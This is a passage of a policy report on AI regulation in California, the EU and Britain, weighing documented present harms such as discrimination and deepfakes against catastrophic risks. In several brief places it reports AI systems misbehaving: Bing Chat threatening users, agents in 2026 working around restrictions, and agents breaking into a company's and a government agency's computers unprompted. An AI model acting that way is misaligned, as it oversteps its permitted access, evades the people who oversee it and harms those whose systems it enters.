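If SB 1047 met resistance because its harms were hypothetical, bills on documented harms should have met less, and some did. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. But bills on automated decisions, which address the discrimination Lofgren had listed, met much more resistance.

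One of them, AB 1018, would have required companies and public agencies to tell people when an automated system helped decide matters such as job applications, leases or school admissions. The State Assembly approved it 50 to 16 in June 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Three months later, hours before the session ended, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, postponed it to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, the news organisation CalMatters (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to industry concerns. TechEquity, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, complained of "massive industry opposition" in the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

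The bill returned in August 2026 in a much narrower form. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a business group's account, explains that legislators had removed the requirements for impact assessments and third-party audits, and had limited several other duties to decisions with an adverse outcome. In effect, they shifted the bill's focus from potential to actual harm. Someone refused a flat could learn why and appeal, but developers would no longer have had to check whether their systems refused one group more often than another, a check that would show a legislature how much discrimination there is.

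OCBC still opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. CalMatters' tracking page, *AB 1018*, lists the bill's last step on 30 August 2026, when it became ready for a final debate in the Senate. The two-year session ended the next day with no Senate vote listed, so the bill appears to have lapsed.

The "No Robo Bosses" bill became law on the second attempt. The California Chamber of Commerce labelled the 2025 version a "Cost Driver" in *Employment-Related Legislation Headed to the Governor* (2025). Newsom vetoed that version in October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline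 someone, a ban no other US state has. If they rely primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate its output.

Evidence of harm probably does not explain why Newsom changed his mind within a year. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Changes to the bill's text may also have helped persuade him, but the unions' campaign is the more obvious difference between the two years.

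Business lobby groups that opposed SB 1047 and asked for attention to demonstrable harms largely did not support later laws against those harms. CalChamber (2024) publicised Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 ignored demonstrable risks, but two years later it led the opposition to SB 947. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that CalChamber's stated reason was the bill's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The objection may be sincere, but it applies to bills on hypothetical and demonstrable harms alike, so SB 947's focus on documented harm was not enough to win CalChamber's support.

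Lofgren is harder to judge because members of Congress have no vote on state bills, and she wanted Congress to regulate AI instead. The record that she and other House Democrats cited in a letter consisted of laws "analyzing the risks of AI to the public", mainly a 2020 act that led to a federal framework for managing AI risks. Those laws were useful, but analysis does not give victims of discrimination a remedy.

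Wiener's record is evidence against the idea that people who worry about catastrophe neglect present harms. In July 2025, he voted in the Senate Judiciary Committee for AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. AI safety groups were prominent in organising support for SB 1047, and unions organised support for the bills on automated decisions, but the campaigns often faced the same opponents.

California also used the distinction between actual and potential harm in a 2026 law on companion chatbots. WilmerHale explains that a child "who suffers an actual harm" from a violation, or the child's parent, can sue the operator. The law also requires independent child safety audits, so operators have duties even before a child is harmed.

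### From SB 1047 to SB 53

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. It still aims to prevent catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). But Wiener had dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut models down and the liability provisions they had disliked most.

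The argument for the law also changed. Supporters of SB 1047 had to argue that the state should make companies prevent catastrophes, while supporters of SB 53 only had to argue that the public should know what companies were doing about them. Zeff's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* presented Wiener's campaign as a push for disclosure. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had also asked a group of experts to advise him on advanced AI models, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. They recommended more transparency, which gave him expert backing for a law like SB 53.

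California's legislators have since created ways to check what developers disclose. Under two 2026 laws, the state will register AI auditors and approve independent organisations to assess the risks of large models, but developers can choose whether to use them.

Wiener has begun to cite incidents that have already happened when he warns of a future disaster. In a later letter to AI companies, published by his office, he and other state legislators described the observed behaviour of AI models as "a warning shot to us all". They asked the companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development and let third parties verify them.

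### Why the bill failed

SB 53 is the best evidence that the label "hypothetical" did not decide the outcome of SB 1047. Both bills dealt with catastrophes that had not occurred and targeted the developers of the largest models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties. Other things had changed by 2025, including the models and the federal government, so this is not a controlled comparison. But Newsom would have vetoed both bills if he had treated unproven harm as an absolute bar.

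The timing also suggests that the label had limited effect. The legislature passed SB 1047 after Lofgren's letter, so most legislators evidently did not find her argument decisive. Newsom had the letter and also objections from Nancy Pelosi, Khanna and other influential members of his own party.

Newsom also faced strong pressure from the industry. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a large investor in technology companies, warned Wiener in a letter that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment". Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Their presence gave him a motive for the veto that had little to do with how likely a catastrophe was. This does not prove that lobbying caused the veto, because a governor might care about the state's largest industry without being lobbied.

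The label "hypothetical" probably mattered most to politicians who wanted to oppose the bill without seeming to oppose regulation. A Democrat who called the harms it addressed hypothetical could present a vote against it as support for people facing discrimination or deepfakes. Without that argument, some of them might have stayed silent, which would have made a veto politically riskier for Newsom. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The industry also had other arguments, many of which it used against AB 1018, a bill addressing harms that were already occurring.

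### Whether to wait for evidence

The opponents of SB 1047 were right that legislators need evidence, but companies produce much of it and may have little reason to publish it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that waits for strong evidence may therefore never get it.

They give several reasons why the existing evidence is skewed. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but published no report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Some harms are also hard to measure, such as the subtle biases that remain after developers train a model not to insult people. A good safety record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded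 on its tenth.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

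SB 53 fits this proposal well. SB 1047 also contained many process rules, but its shutdown and liability provisions went further. Someone could therefore consistently oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53. When legislators removed AB 1018's impact assessments, the bill lost process rules for a harm that opponents of SB 1047 had called demonstrable.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. They set a passage from the House Democrats' objections to SB 1047 beside strikingly similar congressional testimony on tobacco from 1965. But by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while no AI system had caused mass casualties by 2024. People may ask for evidence because there isn't much, not only to cause delay. Ozone depletion, which they also mention, is a closer parallel, because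 scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it.

People demand evidence about more immediate harms as well as distant catastrophes. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no "massive evidence" of such discrimination. Someone who wants to avoid regulation can demand more evidence than exists.

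Critics of early regulation reply that rules aimed at speculative risks can do real harm. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the bill would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, which no developer of a general-purpose tool can do. Li feared that the bill would hurt smaller developers, who often depend on models that larger companies release. If rules discouraged such releases, outside researchers would also have fewer models to examine, which could reduce the evidence about the dangers the rules were meant to address. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, add that no past data exists to calibrate estimates of the most extreme risks.

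A legislator can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a cheaper rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage. A disclosure rule that costs $10 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A rule that costs $1 billion a year would have to lower it by 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure either reduction in advance, but the smaller one is much easier to believe.

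Many advocates of evidence-based policy would support process rules for AI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, whose article Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and they also favoured registration and incident reporting. The remaining dispute is over how much these rules cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring companies to register models "practically negligible" but give no figure for the cost. Their claim is plausible for a developer that spends $100 million on training a model, but less so for a small company that uses AI to screen job applicants, which might have to hire a lawyer to find out whether the rule applies to it.

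## The European Union: optional rights risks, a new ban and postponed duties

Opponents of SB 1047 in California called AI catastrophes hypothetical and asked legislators to deal with discrimination and deepfakes instead. Human rights groups in Brussels made a similar complaint about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the experts who drafted the code kept catastrophic risks on the compulsory list throughout the drafting. In March 2025 they moved discrimination to an optional list, which also included sexual deepfakes.

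The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Companies do not have to sign the code and may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Those that sign follow a set procedure for the risks the code lists, but rely largely on their own judgement for any others.

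### The first three drafts

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Its list of systemic risks began with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also included loss of control over autonomous AI and large-scale disinformation, and ended with "large-scale illegal discrimination". CDT Europe, a Brussels group that campaigns for human rights in technology policy, complained that the list omitted invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content.

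The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) required signatories to treat five risks as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight. Signatories only had to "consider" a second group of risks when looking for further systemic risks. This group included privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, such as fake nudes of real people.

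The chairs also said they had chosen the five by looking for harms that could spread quickly, set off other harms, resist reversal or let a few people do great damage. They considered whether international bodies recognised the risk and whether a model's provider could assess it. They gave no extra weight to harms that had already happened. These criteria usually favour catastrophes, but a fake nude that has spread online also meets one of them because it is very hard to undo.

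The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, had four compulsory risks because discrimination had joined privacy and sexual images in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) list the other risks in the appendix, which included major accidents, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. Two of the three were taking part in the drafting, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser. They trace the two tiers to the first draft, but note that the lower tier's label had changed from "additional" to "optional".

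The code used the word "potential" to describe what a company might do about a harm, whereas New Jersey's report on AI used it to describe the harm itself. A provider could accept that people were already using AI to make sexual images of children and still decide that this was not a systemic risk of its own model.

### What a company had to do

Under the third draft, a signatory had to set measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, including at least one it would treat as unacceptable. It had to explain how a model at each tier could lead to harm, which safeguards it would use and how they might fail. It also had to estimate when it would first build a model with the dangerous capabilities, and state what would make it stop developing or selling a model. In an example from the European Commission's full text of the draft, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks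 if it can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's, at no more than the cost of human experts.

CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that companies were to consider optional risks that were reasonably foreseeable, but to select them only if they were "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A company that selected discrimination had to define an acceptable level of risk, though it did not need tiers, and a company that did not select it had no further duties on it under the code. Outside assessors could not be relied on to cover the risks a company left out, because they only had to examine the ones it had selected.

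Calling the risks "optional" was therefore a slight exaggeration, since companies still had some duty to consider foreseeable risks. The chairs used the word for the tiers, not for the risks. But a company could avoid work on discrimination by concluding that the problem was not specific to advanced models.

### Theoretical and evidenced risks

CDT Europe had objected to the order of priorities in its comments on the first draft, calling the list "backwards" for putting speculative risks above "actual risks being posed here and now". It argued that companies would spend their limited resources on whatever the code named, so a list that began with weapons would draw money and staff away from bias. This is the distraction argument applied to compliance budgets. The argument is stronger for small open-source projects, which CDT Europe mentioned, than for the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs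 expected the rules to cover.

CDT Europe had good evidence that models were biased, and it was right that the legal definition of risk includes probability as well as severity. Its remedy was weaker because it asked the drafters to weigh both explicitly, but then proposed ranking the risks from least to most speculative, which leaves severity out.

It also applied different standards to the two kinds of risk. For cyberattacks and weapons, it called for evidence of marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what existing technology creates. For discrimination, it cited research showing that models are biased, which does not establish that they discriminate more than the people or software they replace.

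According to the principles at the front of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), measures should be stricter for "higher risk tiers or uncertain risks of severe harm". For the chairs, not knowing how likely a severe harm was could be a reason for more care, whereas Representative Lofgren had treated the lack of evidence for catastrophes as a reason to hold back.

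Later events support the chairs' position on cyberattacks. CDT Europe wrote in 2024 that there was no clear evidence that "current or imminent models" added significant risk. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. CDT Europe may have been right about the models of 2024, but the code had to work for later models too, and a company that had waited for clear evidence would have had little time to prepare.

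The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result is consistent with CDT Europe's doubts, but the trial did not cover newer models or people with scientific training. CDT Europe had also called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised", a description that fits less well after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents worked around restrictions.

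### The letters of March 2025

Two weeks after the third draft appeared, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. Their parties ranged from the centre-right to the Greens, and the group included the former Spanish minister who had represented the member states. They objected that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which they had never intended, and asked Virkkunen to reject such a code if necessary.

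The legislators' legal argument was that the drafters had confused the question of which models the strictest rules cover with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. A model's capabilities or reach can determine whether the rules cover it. The legislators held that its provider must then assess all systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, whether or not they came from the capabilities that had brought the model under the rules.

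Civil society organisations and several academics also sent Virkkunen a letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They predicted that model providers would choose which rights risks to look at instead of investigating which ones their models posed. Responsibility would pass to the businesses that build products on the models, and providers could refuse to give those businesses information about risks the providers had not selected. Independent assessments would cover only the selected risks. They also said the code would be a poor basis for later technical standards.

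The last consequence they named was a break with international consensus. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, had described sexual images, biased outputs and privacy violations as "already well established" harms. This was awkward for the drafters because Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, was also one of the code's chairs.

The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights and ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on the risks of advanced AI, also signed, so the dispute did not simply divide rights groups from safety groups. In 2024, CDT Europe had wanted risks backed by evidence ranked above speculative ones. The joint letter asked only for rights and child protection to be added to the list, which people who worry about catastrophe can support much more easily.

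Other critics, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, did question the choice of catastrophic risks. In its response, *EU AI Act*, the company again objected to the selection and wanted developers to concentrate on "more immediate concerns" instead of predicting the state of technology years ahead. Fewer compulsory tests for distant dangers would also mean less work for the developers who use its platform. That does not make its argument wrong, but it shows that human rights campaigners are not alone in wanting to focus on present harms.

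### Why the drafters left rights out

The drafters' main reason was the AI Act's legal definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The chairs still held this view when the final code came out. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they called this specificity the core of the definition and urged the Commission to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

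The drafters did not invent this condition, and the legislators gave it too little attention in their letter. However, recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among possible systemic risks. A recital cannot override an article, but this one makes it hard to believe that Parliament meant to leave those harms out.

CDT Europe also challenged the drafters by their own criteria, citing research in which larger models were better at processing African American English but more biased against its speakers. If that finding holds, at least some discrimination does grow with a model's capabilities.

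The drafters' reading tends to exclude harms because they are already common, which matters more than any choice between "may" and "does". If older and weaker models can produce fake nudes, the harm is not specific to frontier models, however many victims it has. A cyberattack that only next year's models could carry out would easily qualify. The drafters could therefore acknowledge that a harm was real and serious and still leave it off the compulsory list.

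Their second reason was that other laws dealt better with rights risks, including the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. This argument has some merit, because whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on what an employer asks it to do, and the model's developer may never find out.

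CDT Europe found gaps in each of these laws. A product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk, and most of the AI Act's safeguards then do not apply to it. If it does count, the maker has to manage only the risks that the maker can reduce through the product's design or by providing information, which may not include a bias inside the model. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act has no such duty.

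The drafters' decision to make rights risks optional is easier to defend for privacy. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues warned that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, could sign the code and still avoid serious work on human rights risks. But they also reported that several European data protection authorities were already investigating the company, so existing law could evidently address some of the harm without the code. No comparable set of regulators was investigating the harmful bias that researchers had found in R1.

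Some work has to happen at the level of the model, and sexual images of children are the clearest example. Researchers were able to find such images in LAION-5B, a large collection of pictures used to train AI, only because the collection was public. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out, most training data is not public, so usually only the developer can find and remove the material. A small business that builds an app on the finished model has no access to that data.

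The joint letter mentions a third reason, making compliance easy by building on safety policies that many companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of those policies failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material. If the drafters based their list on existing company policies, they would also have copied the omissions. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed "pressure from corporate interests". They reported that a participant in a workshop for civil society had spoken of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. This is suggestive but does not establish why the drafters changed the list.

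### The final code

The final code of 10 July 2025 restored risks to rights, but gave them a lower status than risks from weapons or cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways for a company to identify systemic risks.

On the first route, the company lists risks that its model could create, based on five types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories "will draw upon" examples in the code, which include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The company then analyses each risk and decides whether it is systemic. On the second route, four risks always count as systemic: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

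| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | On the list | Always systemic | Always systemic | Always systemic |
| Discrimination | Last on the list | Always systemic, if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not on the main list | Company must consider them | Optional | Company must consider them |

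An appendix sets the important limit by making specificity to high-impact capabilities an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A company must therefore consider fake nudes, but it may stop there if it concludes that weaker models make them just as well.

Before it releases a model, the company must still send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how it identified risks of all five types, including risks to rights. An official can then ask why the company excluded discrimination, which is harder if the company never had to consider it. The company must set tiers for any risk it identifies as systemic, and it may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable. It may not proceed with the model until it has judged the risk acceptable. Rights risks identified as systemic thus get more protection than the third draft gave them.

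ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that companies are to follow this process for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. The process must also consider serious incidents and near misses, so past harm can change what a company must assess next.

The letters probably helped bring this about, since the chairs had invited comments on the draft and the most criticised wording disappeared within four months of the letters. The critics got a change in procedure, but the drafters did not change their reading of the law. Discrimination, one of the five compulsory risks in December 2024, did not return to that list.

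### Grok and the ban on nudification apps

Non-consensual sexual images soon tested this arrangement. The problem already existed in 2023, when more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. CDT Europe asked for such images to count as a systemic risk in 2024, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues warned in March 2025 that developers were building "undressing" apps on general-purpose models.

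The scandal that prompted legislators to act involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs posted by others. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as fake nudes. X restricted the feature in January 2026, and later that month the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act.

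xAI had signed the code's safety and security chapter the summer before. Its signature did not stop Grok from producing the images, but this does not prove that a place on the compulsory list would have done so. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the code had little force behind it at the time. The investigation of X also gives the drafters some support, since officials were able to act quickly under one of the other laws they had pointed to. They acted after the event, however, when the images had already spread.

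The ban came through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, before the Grok scandal. The original proposal did not mention nudification, and the European Parliament and the member states added the ban during negotiations in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December.

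Campaigners had long wanted action on these images, but the ban is not quite what they had asked for. In the joint letter, they sought duties for companies that train general-purpose models, which could include cleaning training data and testing what the models produce. The ban on nudification apps instead addresses a harmful use once the underlying capability exists. CDT Europe had warned in 2024 that careless enforcement against sexual images could block useful material such as sex education. That risk is small for an app that only undresses people, but larger for a general chatbot.

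### The postponed duties

The same amendment delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare were due to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. They will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can show this. CSIS describes the Act as product safety law that "heavily relies" on such standards. Without them, a company selling software that screens job applicants has to guess what a regulator will accept. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce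 the rules.

Cost was the other reason for the delay. The Commission presented the omnibus as a way to reduce burdens on business and make Europe more competitive. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but proposed a delay four months later.

In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations, including trade unions, called the package the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. They were objecting to proposed changes to data protection and the AI Act, not just the delay. Their wording is strong for a postponement, which leaves the duties in the law. But the EU could postpone them again, and protection that starts in December 2027 will not help people wronged by high-risk systems before then.

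### Why one harm led to a ban and others to a delay

Framing may explain why the omnibus banned some AI uses but postponed duties for others. Legislators banned apps that make fake nudes, which had visible victims. They may have felt able to wait on discrimination in hiring and welfare because the law classes it as "high-risk", a term that makes it sound like something that has yet to happen.

The timing of the ban supports the first half of this reading. Legislators had known about nudification apps since at least 2023, and in March 2025 the code's drafters still treated the images as an optional matter. Then, in the winter of 2025, huge numbers of people saw the harm happening in public on a major social network. No comparable change in the technology or the law would explain why the ban came when it did.

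The second half is much weaker. The Commission proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, so nobody had chosen to put victims of fake nudes ahead of victims of biased software. The ban had a separate origin and ended up in the same law because the omnibus was already under negotiation when legislators wanted a ban.

High-risk systems have had visible victims too. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a self-learning algorithm to help choose which applications to check. The scandal brought down the government in 2021 and was well known to the people who worked on the AI Act. The EU still postponed the rules for welfare systems, which suggests that visible victims are not enough to prevent a delay.

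Missing standards explain the difference better, though not completely. The rules for hiring software need an agreed measure of accuracy, while a ban on using AI to undress people without their consent does not. But the postponement also covers duties that depend much less on technical standards, such as public authorities' duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission could reply that its guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late, so some authorities would not have known whether they needed an assessment. But it had an alternative to waiting, because the Act lets it write its own rules if standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, as CDT Europe had noted in its comments on the code.

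The cost to businesses explains both the ban on nudification apps and the delay to the high-risk rules. Few legitimate businesses lose money when nudification apps disappear, and no government wants to defend them. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers, hospitals and public offices across the EU, many of which had reasons to ask for more time. One scandal is enough to get a harm banned when the ban costs businesses little, but rules on harms built into ordinary business can be delayed even after several scandals. This explanation is hard to test with a single law, but it also fits the resistance to California's bill on automated decisions.

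The delay also weakens the drafters' case for leaving rights risks to other laws. In March 2025, they could point to the AI Act's rules for finished systems, which were less than 17 months away. The omnibus postponed most of those rules to the end of 2027. Until then, a provider can decide that discrimination is not specific to its advanced model, and an employer who uses the model to rank applicants does not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. Data protection and equality law still apply, but their enforcement mostly depends on applicants who suspect that something went wrong and can show it.

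## Britain from the Bletchley summit to the agent incidents of 2026

Britain has no general law on AI, so its debate has been about what a summit should discuss, what a government institute should study and whom ministers should consult. In Brussels, rights groups and officials argued instead over the text of a law and its code of practice. British governments had warned since 2023 that people might lose control of advanced AI. In mid-2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of a company and a government agency without anyone telling them to.

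### The Bletchley Declaration and the open letter

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that AI "has the potential to transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity". They noted that AI was already used in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and that it posed "significant risks, including in those domains of daily life". For the most capable models, which they called frontier AI, they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

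The governments therefore hedged the benefits about as much as the harms. They stated as fact that people were using AI, but not that it had helped or hurt anybody. This even-handed wording still understated the present harms, because police had by then wrongly arrested people after facial recognition errors.

Their priorities were less balanced than their wording. They affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with bias, privacy and other everyday problems, but called a better understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent". Both items on their agenda for further work concerned frontier AI, while for everyday problems they welcomed efforts already under way in other international bodies. That was a reasonable division of labour for a two-day meeting, provided the other bodies did the work. The drafters of the EU's code later defended their own list in much the same way.

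Unions and rights groups had already objected. On 30 October, two days before the summit, the campaign group Connected by Data (2023) announced an open letter to Sunak in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The group had coordinated the letter with the TUC, a federation of British trade unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed, including Amnesty International and the civil liberties group Liberty.

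The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that for millions of people the harms were "felt in the here and now", including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Amnesty International UK separately urged governments not to let "alarmist narratives" shape their commitments.

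The letter came before the declaration, so its signatories were objecting to the guest list and the agenda, not to how governments worded the risks. The guest list was harder to defend than the agenda. A host can argue that bias belongs in another forum, but that does not explain why unions should have less say than technology companies about a technology that the government itself had said "will fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another".

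Their case against the agenda depended on the word "remote", a forecast for which they gave no evidence. They also predicted that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is true of some measures, such as incident reporting, but a rule against unfair loan decisions does not help anyone notice that a model has escaped from a test.

### From safety to security

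Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to The Independent, Sunak wanted it to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, describes the institute as concerned mainly with security risks and loss of control over AI, and partly with harms to society.

The Labour government elected in 2024 put more emphasis on growth. On 13 January 2025, it endorsed a plan for AI that it had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. In its formal response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government wrote that if AI kept developing at its current pace, it "could be the government's single biggest lever" for achieving its goals. In a press release the same day, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), it dropped both the condition and the "could" and announced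 that AI "will deliver a decade of national renewal". Press officers often leave out such qualifications, but the firmer version makes anyone who questions a particular system appear to be delaying the country's renewal.

A month later, and days after an international summit in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

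Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey. His department was addressing bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination by AI. That may be useful, but it is different from having government scientists test the leading models for bias.

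Kyle also insisted that the Institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, which Sunak's 2023 description contradicts. But if the staff had done little work on bias, the government was mainly withdrawing a promise to do that work rather than ending an existing programme.

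Critics saw a real change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected on security grounds, arguing that frontier models themselves endangered national security because they were vulnerable to cyberattacks.

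The change had more to do with who causes the harm than with whether the harm is present or future. The Institute was to do more work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which were present harms. It would study what criminals and hostile states do with AI, and also risks that come, in Kyle's words, "from the models themselves". It would not focus on bias, which often harms people when an employer, a police force or a ministry uses AI for its intended purpose.

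### The breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare

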